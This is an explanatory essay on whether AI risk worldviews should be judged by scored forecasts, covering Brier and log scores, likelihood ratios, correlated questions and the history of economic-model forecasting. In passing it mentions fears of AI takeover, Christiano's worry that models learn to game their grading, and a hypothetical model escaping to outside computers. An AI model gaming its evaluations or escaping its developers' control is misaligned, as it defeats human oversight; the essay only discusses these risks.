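# Should AI risk worldviews have to earn credibility through scored forecasts?

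## What would it mean for an AI risk worldview to earn credibility by forecasting?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and the disagreement is usually between worldviews, which are connected sets of beliefs, shared by a group of people, about how AI will develop, how dangerous it is and why. Their proponents have mostly argued for them in essays, books and talks, without building a record of predictions that an outsider could grade. One proposed remedy is for them to publish scored forecasts. A scored forecast is a dated probability for an event with written criteria, which someone grades with a fixed formula once the outcome is known.

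Paul Christiano's prominent warning of November 2026 falls far short of that standard. Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). On its own, the sentence can't be scored, because "high risk" could mean 10% or 70%, and the sentence contains no definition of a takeover, no exact closing date and no judge to rule on whether one had happened.

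Christiano filled some of these gaps in the same lecture. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He also said that if development continues as rapidly as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went at full speed. Constantin (2026) used the lower figure in the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised the message as a 50% chance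 that things "end disastrously" if the industry goes as fast as it can. These figures are compatible, since they cover different periods and assume different speeds of development, but a reader who saw only one of them would have a poor idea of what Christiano had committed himself to.

Two problems would remain even if he wrote the criteria down. The coin flip is a conditional forecast, a probability for one event given that another occurs, so it would go unscored if governments slowed AI development. A takeover of the kind he describes would also probably leave nobody able to score the forecast. If so, the only outcome anyone could score is that no takeover happened, which always favours whoever gave the lower probability.

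### The worldviews in dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute regard takeover as the default outcome. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that present training methods give a system aims that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would pursue those aims at humanity's expense. Christiano also fears takeover but considers it a serious risk rather than a near-certainty. According to Field, he worries that training rewards systems for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading.

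The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its members expect AI to take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* placed the start of that loop 2 to 10 years away. Its later and more definite *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it earliest in the group, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

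The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, also in April 2025. They argue that benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, some time after a laboratory develops it, so institutions have many chances to shape the result. A technology can be normal in this sense and still have large effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think society will transform only as fast as people and organisations change.

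Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are optimistic about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to aim at what its makers intend. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they point out that developers can inspect and alter everything inside a neural network, which no parent or employer can do with a human mind. They argue that this makes AI much easier to control than pessimists think.

Finally, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts AI's capabilities. In September, he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that machines still struggle with many things that smart people can usually do, such as not making things up. Two months later, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he added that reliability may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies are investing.

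These people are answering different questions, so they are not all direct rivals. Marcus is mostly asking what AI can do, the AI Futures Project how soon it will automate research, and Narayanan and Kapoor how quickly a capable system changes society. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Christiano, and with Belrose and Pope, about what a trained system ends up aiming at. These last three camps each have an alignment theory, a claim about how training shapes what an AI system aims at and when that goes wrong. Someone could accept both the AI Futures Project's dates and Belrose and Pope's optimism, and so expect safe superintelligence soon. If AI passes some very hard test in 2027, that counts against Marcus's view but is no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's view to Belrose's.

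People can also accept only part of a worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a reader may accept their case for slow economic effects and reject their case that AI is controllable, since the arguments hardly overlap. They count predictions as only one part of a worldview, alongside its assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, tools of inquiry and possibly values. They write that the core of their own worldview is a causal account of how AI and society affect each other, not any of the specific impacts they expect. A forecaster's score bears directly on the predictions, but how much it should affect the credibility of the rest is debatable.

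### From a claim to a score

Someone who wanted a question that bears on Christiano's worry and closes soon might ask whether, before 1 January 2028, a major AI developer will publicly confirm that one of its models ran for a week on computers outside the developer's control. The question writer would have to list the major developers, decide whether a leaked memo counts as confirmation, and name a judge. The question's resolution is the judge's ruling under criteria written in advance.

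Much of the trouble in AI forecasting starts at this stage. Lifland and colleagues count AI researchers as superhuman roughly when a company would rather rely on them alone than have the world's best human team and no AI. This definition is more precise than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual term for AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks. But companies are unlikely to face exactly that choice, so a judge would have to infer what one would do. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI is even harder to judge, because developers might build it without anyone being able to tell, even afterwards.

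Once a forecaster has answered many questions, a reader can check their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

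Two common formulas account for both calibration and informativeness. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

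Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, offers a case to test them on. He writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven mathematics problems. Alexander counts this forecast among many cases in which forecasters underestimated AI. The table compares the 5% forecast with an invented rival's forecast of 40%.

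| Probability given | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 |

The rival scores better on both formulas if the event happens, and the 5% forecasters score better on both if it does not. A single question that resolves "yes" cannot show whether 5% was a blunder or a reasonable estimate for an unlikely event.

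Both formulas are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the best score by stating the probability they actually believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance is q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only where p equals q, so stating a higher or lower number makes the expected score worse. Some formulas that look just as sensible lack this property. If the penalty were simply the distance between p and the outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 100%, and would therefore do better by claiming to be certain.

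The Brier and log scores differ most over events that hardly anyone expected. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gave it no chance takes an infinite penalty under the log score, which no later forecasts can offset. In a dispute about catastrophe, choosing a formula therefore means deciding how heavily to penalize people who underestimate the risk.

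### Three versions of the proposal

People who say that worldviews should earn credibility may have any of three arrangements in mind. The mildest is a voluntary record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events, which is to their credit, although they were grading themselves. At the end of 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set out ten challenges for AI. Marcus also twice offered to bet Elon Musk a million dollars against Musk's predictions. Musk did not reply, which a voluntary system allows.

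Under a second arrangement, groups would need a good forecasting record to receive funding or deference. A foundation might give money only to groups with scored forecasts, or an official might take a group's word on unsettled questions only if it had done well on settled ones. Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, thinks forecasts could enter AI policy and grantmaking quickly because the people most involved in AI safety already take them seriously. But he also reports that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. A funder who relied on good general forecasting records would therefore have trusted people who expected too little progress in AI.

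A formal requirement would oblige a worldview's advocates to submit forecasts before some institution would hear them, and it would meet resistance that a voluntary record does not. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the kind of forecasting that produces detailed scenarios as meaningful only within their rivals' worldview, so a rule that demanded it would favour those rivals from the start. The objection has less force against narrow questions, and the two have made narrow predictions themselves, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections. Writers at Convergence Analysis, a research group, would use scenario planning alongside forecasting. A planner tests a strategy against several plausible futures without predicting which one will happen, and may learn which questions are worth forecasting.

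### For and against

The case for scored forecasts is that without them, someone whose prediction fails faces few consequences. In April 2024, as Marcus recounts, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus considers this the old prediction with a new date. With written criteria, the 2024 prediction would have been scored before Musk made the next one. Waiting for more evidence can't replace scoring, because the camps interpret the evidence differently. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in the debate over how fast people are adopting AI, each side seems to grow more certain as the data come in. Forecasters have to say beforehand what the data will be, which is how the psychologist Philip Tetlock could test political experts over two decades.

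Some advocates hope for winnowing as well as a record of scored forecasts. Winnowing happens when a worldview loses adherents, funding or influence because its forecasts did worse than its rivals'. A camp that shrinks because its main donor goes bankrupt has not been winnowed, nor has one whose followers stay after its forecasts fail.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, makes the fullest argument against letting AI risk worldviews earn credibility by forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasting as an academic exercise or as a help to private decision-makers. But they deny that a good record on ordinary questions makes a forecaster credible about extinction. If a forecaster with a fine record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe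 it, because skill at predicting elections does not carry over to predicting alien landings.

Even if a record did carry over, it might not reveal who exaggerates small risks. They compare a forecaster who always states the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the events outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand would be enough. That is still far more than any person will answer, so scoring would not expose an advocate who says 1% when the true probability is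 one in a million.

Rival camps may also expect the same things in the short run, in which case no scoring rule can separate them. In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and failed to find any. Their joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, records that they all thought AI matching top humans at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029.

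That overlap has since shrunk. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast superhuman AI researchers for 2027. On the same day, Kapoor and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had unambiguously rejected the research papers leading AI agents produced in their tests, and concluded that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. If both groups made numerical forecasts about the same milestone, a judge could score them against each other by January 2028. The result would be evidence about how fast AI is progressing, but would hardly help settle whether Yudkowsky or Belrose is right about what goals superhuman AI systems would have.

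## How does a forecasting record count as evidence for one worldview over another?

If two camps forecast the same events, a judge can say which scored better. The log score also measures how far that result should move a reader from one worldview towards the other. The difference between the two camps' total log scores is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one camp gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave to it. This identity is central to the approach that the statistician Philip Dawid (1984) called prequential in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. Dawid explains in *Prequential Analysis* that the word blends "predictive" and "sequential". In this approach, forecasters make their forecasts one at a time, each before its outcome is known, and a judge then compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

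### From scores to odds

In a hypothetical example, people who hold worldview A expect AI agents to take over much office work within a year or two, and people who hold worldview B expect the change to take decades. Each group forecasts three events for the coming year.

| Event | A's forecast | B's forecast | Did it happen? | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent runs an online shop at a profit for six months | 80% | 40% | Yes | 2.00 |
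| A large accounting firm halves its intake of graduates | 70% | 30% | No | 0.43 |
| An AI-written novel reaches a national bestseller list | 60% | 20% | Yes | 3.00 |

The accounting firm did not halve its intake, so the ratio in that row compares the 30% and the 70% that the camps gave to "no". Multiplying the three ratios gives about 2.57. The log scores give the same result. A's add up to −1.94 and B's to −2.88, and the difference of 0.94 is the natural logarithm of 2.57.

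A reader applies the ratio by multiplying their earlier odds by it, following Bayes's formula as Dawid and Musio (2014) state it in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*. If A and B are the only candidates, a reader who thought them equally likely should now give A 72%. Someone who gave A 20% should move to 39%, and someone who gave it 1% should move to about 2.5%. The record can't determine which probability a reader should start with.

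Dawid and Vovk show in *Prequential probability* that the ratio can also be read as a gambler's winnings. A gambler who believes A starts with £1 and bets against B's adherents at odds they consider fair. They think the online shop has a 40% chance of success, so they will pay £2.50 for each £1 staked on it if it succeeds. The gambler follows A's forecast, putting 80p on "yes" and 20p on "no", and has £2 when the shop succeeds. After all three events, the gambler has £2.57. If the winnings kept growing without limit, readers would have good reason to stop trusting B's forecasts.

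Dawid points out in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* that neither worldview has to be true for this to work. In the long run the ratio favours the camp whose forecasts are closer to the true probabilities, so the winner may only be less wrong than the loser. The judge also ignores what the camps would have forecast if events had gone differently, so a camp gets no credit for an expectation it never published.

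### How many questions it takes

The two camps in the example disagree sharply, which makes their record unusually informative. Suppose instead that A's adherents say 60% on every question, B's say 50%, and A is right, so 60% of the events happen. Each event that happens adds ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182 nats (units of natural logarithm), to A's lead, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.223. A's lead therefore grows by an average of 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.02 nats, per question.

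A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 would take a reader from even odds to about 95% confidence in worldview A over worldview B. This requires ln 20, or about 3 nats, of evidence. If A's adherents correctly say 60% and B's say 50%, each question yields about 0.02 nats on average, so roughly 150 independent questions are needed. If A's adherents correctly say 80% and B's say 50%, each question yields about 0.19 nats and 16 questions are enough. Tripling the disagreement makes each question almost ten times as informative, so a judge should look for questions on which the camps are far apart.

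These figures are averages, and luck can easily change the result. With 150 questions and forecasts of 60% against 50%, B would still be ahead about one time in ten even though A is right. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, an article in the journal of the forecasting platform Metaculus, simulates contests between a forecaster who always states the true probability and rivals whose forecasts contain random errors. A rival who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average won about 24% of the 50-question contests. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test identified the better forecaster less than half the time.

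Even more questions are needed if neither camp is right. If the events actually happen 56% of the time, A's 60% is closer than B's 50%, but each question adds only about 0.004 nats of evidence for A on average, so reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 takes more than 750 questions.

### Questions that resolve together

These calculations assume that each question is a separate test. Suppose A's adherents give each of twenty questions an 80% chance of resolving "yes", B's adherents give each 50%, and all twenty depend on whether one new AI model works. If it does, every question resolves "yes", and someone who multiplied the ratios would get 1.6 to the power of 20, or about 12,000 to 1. The true ratio is 1.6 to 1, because all twenty answers reflect a single event.

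Most sets of questions fall between full independence and this extreme. If every pair of n results has correlation r, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent, so they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about two, independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, since the formula never exceeds 1/r, which is two here.

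Biologists face this problem when they measure many cells from a few animals. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* gives the example of 20 heart cells from each of 10 animals, with a correlation of 0.5 between cells from the same animal. The 200 measurements carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. A biologist who wants more information should add animals, and by the same reasoning a judge of AI forecasts should add questions from more subject areas and years. If questions came in groups of 20, with the same correlation within each group and none between groups, the contest between forecasts of 80% and 50% would need about 180 questions instead of 16.

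Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the ceilings on information from such sources tend to be "remarkably low". They focused especially on sources with normally distributed errors, which they considered a reasonable approximation in many cases. Yes-or-no forecasts fit that pattern only loosely, so "about two" is a rough guide to the size of the loss.

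Questions about AI progress are likely to be correlated because models tend to improve on many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) at once, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in its benchmark scores. These figures describe how models compare with one another, not how forecast questions resolve, so 0.73 can't be used as r in the formula. But they suggest that one unexpectedly strong model could settle questions about mathematics, programming and office work at once. A chip shortage or a fall in investment could settle them the other way.

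Correlated questions also reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes someone in 2023 who is forecasting American politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster averages over both results, while a gambler picks a winner, fits every other answer to that guess, and has an even chance of an excellent record. If many gamblers enter, the top scorer probably got there through overconfidence. A camp that bases all its answers on one guess about the speed of AI progress could win the same way without intending to gamble. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts made on different dates.

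Another remedy is to take forecasts one at a time, as Dawid insists. Once a few of the twenty linked questions had resolved "yes", B's adherents would raise their forecasts for the rest, and the remaining ratios would fall towards 1. The judge could then multiply all the ratios without estimating any correlation. This only works if both camps keep updating their forecasts, which takes far more effort than publishing one list of predictions.

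### Predicting and explaining afterwards

Few camps have anything like 150 resolved forecasts. They usually offer an explanation of what has already happened, and readers have to decide how much credit to give it. The economist Carl Christ, in *Assessing Applied Econometric Results*, worked through the same problem for economic models in 1993. He imagined a set of equations that closely matches American data from 1950 to 1991, and described three ways in which an economist might have arrived at it:

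- The economist builds the model in 1992 and fits it to all the data.
- The economist builds it in 1992, fits it only to the data up to 1971, and uses it to "predict" the next twenty years.
- The economist builds it in 1972, fits it to the data up to 1971, and then waits while the next twenty years unfold.

Christ argued that the model from 1972 deserves the most confidence, even if the equations are identical in all three cases. Its author did not know that an oil crisis was coming in 1973, whereas an economist working in 1992 would have known and tried different equations until one accounted for it. The economist would still know about the crisis if the data after 1971 were held back, so Christ saw little difference between the two models from 1992.

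Carl Christ worried that a model can fit accidents in past data along with the lasting patterns. A straight line can pass through any two points and a parabola through any three, but a curve chosen this way will almost certainly miss the next point. Christ quoted Wesley Mitchell, who wrote in 1927 that a competent statistician could transform almost any pair of time series so that their correlation exceeded 0.9. Milton Friedman made a similar complaint in 1940 about Jan Tinbergen's pioneering model of the American economy. Tinbergen had chosen his variables and time lags because they produced high correlations, so in Friedman's view the equations merely restated selected data.

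Philosophers call fitting a theory to known facts accommodation, and they have long disagreed about whether successful prediction is stronger evidence. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell gave special weight to successful predictions, while John Stuart Mill thought they mostly impressed the uninformed. John Maynard Keynes later sided with Mill. In Mill and Keynes's view, how well a fact supports a theory depends on the relation between the two, not on when someone learned the fact. If one economist wrote down an equation in 1972 and another wrote down the same equation in 1992, it would forecast the year 2000 equally well for both. In 1915, Einstein used general relativity to derive a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades but couldn't explain. The theory had nothing he could adjust to get the right answer, and physicists treated the result as strong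 evidence even though it predicted nothing new.

The Mercury example suggests that whether a theory came before or after the evidence matters mainly as a clue to how freely its author could adjust it to fit the facts. Physicists could inspect Einstein's equations and see that he had little freedom to adjust them. Readers can't check a worldview set out in essays this way, and its authors usually have plenty of freedom, so for AI risk the case for preferring predictions to explanations of known facts is strong.

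Likelihood ratios automatically penalise a worldview that is flexible enough to explain any result. Suppose people who hold one worldview could explain any score on next year's hardest AI test, and so give a 10% chance to each of ten equal bands. Their rivals give a 50% chance to one band. If the score falls in that band, the ratio is 5 to 1 in favour of the rivals' worldview, even though both groups can explain the result afterwards.

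A camp could try to save time by working out what it would have forecast in 2022 about the years since. This has the same weakness as holding back the data after 1971, and the choice of questions can also leak the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor can already grade the answer, it must be "yes", because a "no" couldn't be confirmed until 2040. Waiting for new data is safe but slow. Trygve Haavelmo once told Christ, only half joking, that economists should formulate their models, go fishing for 50 years and then compare the models with the new data.

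### Who or what to blame for a miss

Even a genuine prediction tests more than the worldview behind it. One earlier question was whether a major AI developer will confirm a week-long escape by one of its models before 2028. To get from "training gives AI systems aims that nobody chose" to a probability for that event, a forecaster must also make assumptions about whether developers will build capable enough agents, whether their security will fail, and whether they will notice the escape and admit it. If no developer confirms an escape, believers can keep their worldview and give up one of these assumptions. This is the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that people can only test hypotheses in groups.

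Victor Zarnowitz wrote in *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting* (1992) that the public judges economists by their forecasts and so fails to distinguish a bad model from a bad assumption about outside events. He noted that one could argue for holding economists responsible mainly for the model.

Stating a probability in advance limits how much a camp can protect its worldview by excusing a failed forecast, though it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a camp thinks a confirmed escape by some deadline is 90% likely if developers are candid and 5% likely if they are not, and gives candour a 60% chance. Its forecast should be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5%, or 56%. A rival camp says 5%. If the deadline passes without a confirmed escape, the likelihood ratio is 0.44/0.95, so the odds on the first camp's worldview relative to its rival's fall by slightly more than half. The first camp should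 also lower its estimate of the chance that developers are candid from 60% to about 14%.

If the camp had been 95% sure the developers would be candid, it would have forecast about 86%, and the same miss would have divided its odds by almost seven. "The developers hid it" is a legitimate excuse, but the camp has to allow for that possibility beforehand by making a less confident forecast. A camp that makes confident forecasts and finds a new excuse after every miss can keep its worldview, but its score will keep getting worse.

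A judge can't tell from the score which of the beliefs behind a forecast was false. The judge can narrow this down by asking about each assumption separately, for example whether a whistleblower will reveal an escape that a developer has hidden.

Comparing forecasting records also assumes that the judge resolves questions correctly. In earlier work, Paleka and colleagues found that an automated method of resolving questions made mistakes 1% to 5% of the time. If one forecaster gives 99.9% to an event, another gives 90%, and the judge wrongly rules that it did not happen, the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 against the more confident forecaster, whose forecast was closer to the truth. A very confident forecaster therefore has reason to give a less extreme probability to allow for a wrong ruling.

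### Scoring a person, a model or a worldview

A forecasting score is first of all evidence about the forecaster. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which uses two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, treats forecasting skill as a lasting trait. People who had been highly accurate tended to remain so, and intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. One camp could therefore outscore another because it had recruited better forecasters.

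An economic model is easier to separate from its author, since anyone who runs the same equations with the same inputs gets the same forecast. But Zarnowitz reports that economists adjust their models' output to reflect recent events, and that these adjustments make the forecasts of different models more alike. A published record therefore reflects both the equations and the judgment of the person who adjusted the output. Economists also have reason to think that a valid model can forecast badly.

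Worldviews are even harder to score, because they have no equations or official spokesperson, and people who share one may give different numbers. Averaging each camp's forecasts would favor the larger camp, since Zarnowitz notes that averages tend to be more accurate over time than most of the individual forecasts in them. A camp with fifty forecasters would have an advantage over a camp with three, whatever the merits of their worldviews. A fairer contest would match the camps in size and past accuracy. Alternatively, the same skilled forecasters could answer every question twice, once assuming each worldview is true, after each camp had checked that they understood its view.

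Dawid avoids this difficulty by treating the forecaster as a black box. He assesses performance and deliberately ignores the "truth/beauty" of any theory behind it. Anyone who uses forecasting records to choose between worldviews also needs a reason to think that the worldviews, rather than their adherents' skill, produced the difference in performance.

### Fair terms for a comparison

Zarnowitz listed seven reasons why it is hard to say how good economic forecasts are. All seven have counterparts in AI, and they can be turned into conditions for a fair comparison.

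| Condition | What it means for AI forecasts |
|---|---|
| Forecasters give explicit, checkable forecasts, and enough of them | "High risk" does not qualify, and one lucky date proves little |
| The judge allows for easy and hard periods | A year of steady progress is easier to forecast than the year of a breakthrough |
| The judge allows for easy and hard subjects | A smooth trend in computing power is easier to forecast than a change in the law |
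| The judge considers which errors matter to users | A regulator may fear one missed disaster more than ten false alarms |
| The judge uses several measures of error and a naive benchmark | Forecasters should beat a simple rule such as "the trend continues" |
| The judge looks for persistent bias, in a large enough sample | Several years of underestimating AI may reflect a few shared surprises |
| Forecasters disclose their methods and assumptions | Each camp says which parts of a forecast follow from its worldview |

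The period a forecasting record covers can make a large difference to how good it looks. In forecasts of real economic growth from five widely used American sources between 1971 and 1985, Zarnowitz found an average error of 1.2 percentage points for periods of expansion and 3.0 points for recessions. Someone who had forecast only during expansions would have looked much more skilful than someone who had also forecast during recessions.

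The choice of error measure can reverse how forecasters rank. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another, who knows nothing about the rare events but is somewhat better than chance on the coin flips, gets about 0.10, which is the better score. A judge who ranked AI risk camps by average Brier score could therefore overlook the camp best at predicting rare disasters.

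Comparing forecasts with a naive benchmark guards against another mistake, which is giving too much credit for a small error on an easy question. Between 1959 and 1967, the professional forecasts of American inflation that Zarnowitz collected were wrong by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Assuming that each year's inflation would equal the previous year's would have produced an average error of 0.3 points.

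## What did forecasting records do to rival models of the economy?

Economists have scored rival models against events since the 1940s, so their history shows how forecasting records can affect a school of thought. Most of these contests involved structural models, whose equations are meant to represent how people and firms behave, not only past patterns in the data. Each school used its models to advise governments. Keynesians, who followed John Maynard Keynes in thinking that total spending determines output and employment, used their models to argue that governments could reduce unemployment by spending more or taxing less. Monetarists thought the amount of money in circulation mattered more.

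### Klein's model and two naive rules

In the 1940s Lawrence Klein, who later won a Nobel prize for his models, built a sixteen-equation Keynesian model of the American economy from interwar data. Andrew Marshall then checked it against data from 1946 and 1947. One equation overestimated 1946 output by $61 billion, when the whole economy produced about $115 billion (both in 1934 prices), and the consumption equation was about 15% too low in both years. Christ (1951), in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, dropped or rewrote the worst equations, re-estimated the model with those two years added, and used it to predict 1948.

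For comparison he used two naive benchmarks. The first set each variable's 1948 value equal to its 1947 value, and the second added the change from 1946 to 1947. The table shows four of his thirteen variables.

| Variable in 1948 | Actual | Christ's model | Same value as 1947 | Same change as the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private output (billions of 1934 dollars) | 90.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
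| Consumption (billions of 1934 dollars) | 82.8 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 76.9 |
| Private wage bill (billions of current dollars) | 114.7 | 107.6 | 104.7 | 117.9 |
| Price level (1934 = 1) | 2.03 | 2.17 | 1.88 | 2.19 |

Each naive rule came closer than the model on seven of the thirteen variables. The model's prediction for private output was 20% too low, while assuming no change would have given an error of 3%. The model got the direction of change wrong for six variables, including output, employment and consumption. Yet almost every equation, on its own, fitted 1948 about as well as it had the earlier years, so an economist who checked only those fits would have thought the model sound.

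Christ still thought the model was useful because a naive rule can't estimate the effects of a new tax. Milton Friedman, who later became the leading monetarist, disagreed in a comment printed with the paper. He argued that a naive rule does give an estimate, which is that the tax will have no effect. If a model predicts yearly changes no better than that rule, he said, its builder has no evidence that it predicts the effects of policy any better, and believing that it does is "a pure act of faith".

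Klein blamed Christ's data, which showed real output falling by more than 10% from 1946 to 1947 although employment had risen by 2.5 million. He also pointed out that he had published forecasts from his original model in advance. They put net national product at $121.6 billion for 1946 and $104.5 billion for the 1947 fiscal year, while Christ's figures were $115.2 billion for 1946 and $103.3 billion for calendar 1947. If Christ's data were right, Klein had forecast fairly well, and if they were wrong, Friedman could conclude nothing from the test. Klein thought they were wrong and that his 1947 forecast had actually been too low.

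Friedman expected economists to eventually judge further models of this kind to be failures, but they embraced them for the next twenty years. Diebold (1997), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, calls the 1950s and 1960s a golden age for Keynesian structural forecasting, when universities and governments routinely used the models. One year of disputed data was probably too little to dissuade them. The naive rules also couldn't help a finance minister decide whether to cut taxes or raise spending.

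### The Federal Reserve's model and Nelson's equations

By the mid-1960s the models had grown so large that only teams could build them. *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019) describes the FRB-MIT-Penn model, which the Federal Reserve, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Pennsylvania developed between 1966 and 1970. The Federal Reserve wanted forecasts and a way to trace the effects of its decisions. The academics, led by Franco Modigliani and Albert Ando, wanted to settle the debate over a 1963 study in which Friedman and David Meiselman reported that output was more closely and stably related to money than to the spending that Keynesians emphasised. The debate took up a hundred pages of one issue of the *American Economic Review*, but even tests on data outside the original samples did not show whose equation was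 better.

The two camps later tried to agree on a test. Modigliani held that changes in short-term interest rates were independent of changes in the government debt held by the public, and the monetarists Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer disagreed. The monetarists suggested estimating the equations on data up to the end of 1961 and then predicting interest rates for the next five years. Robert Rasche, who replied for Modigliani, accepted three of Meltzer's four proposed tests. Backhouse and Cherrier could not establish whether anyone ran them. Much of the correspondence was about what a good model ought to be able to predict.

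Charles Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, compared that large model's forecasts with those of ARIMA equations, which predict each variable only from its own past values and past random shocks. The simplest version predicts next quarter's output as a constant plus some fraction of this quarter's. Using these equations requires no knowledge of economics, and Christ later called the method "mindless data mining". Yet Diebold treats Nelson's paper as the classic among several early-1970s studies in which simple extrapolations often forecast the economy as well as the large Keynesian models did.

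The model's builders had their own doubts about its short-run forecasts. Ando told the project's sponsors that he was not optimistic about them, and Edward Gramlich, who helped lead the Federal Reserve's side, admitted in 1969 that they left something to be desired. The team also had to weigh theory against accuracy. In 1968 the Federal Reserve's economists found that removing current income from the consumption equations reduced errors. Modigliani objected that the variable belonged there because people may spend a temporary windfall on durable goods such as cars.

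Brunner thought such adjustments had gone too far for anyone to learn much from the forecasts. He argued that builders needed so much "pragmatic numerology" to make a model fit that even good forecasts would not support the theory behind it. If he was right, bad forecasts would not be strong evidence against the theory either.

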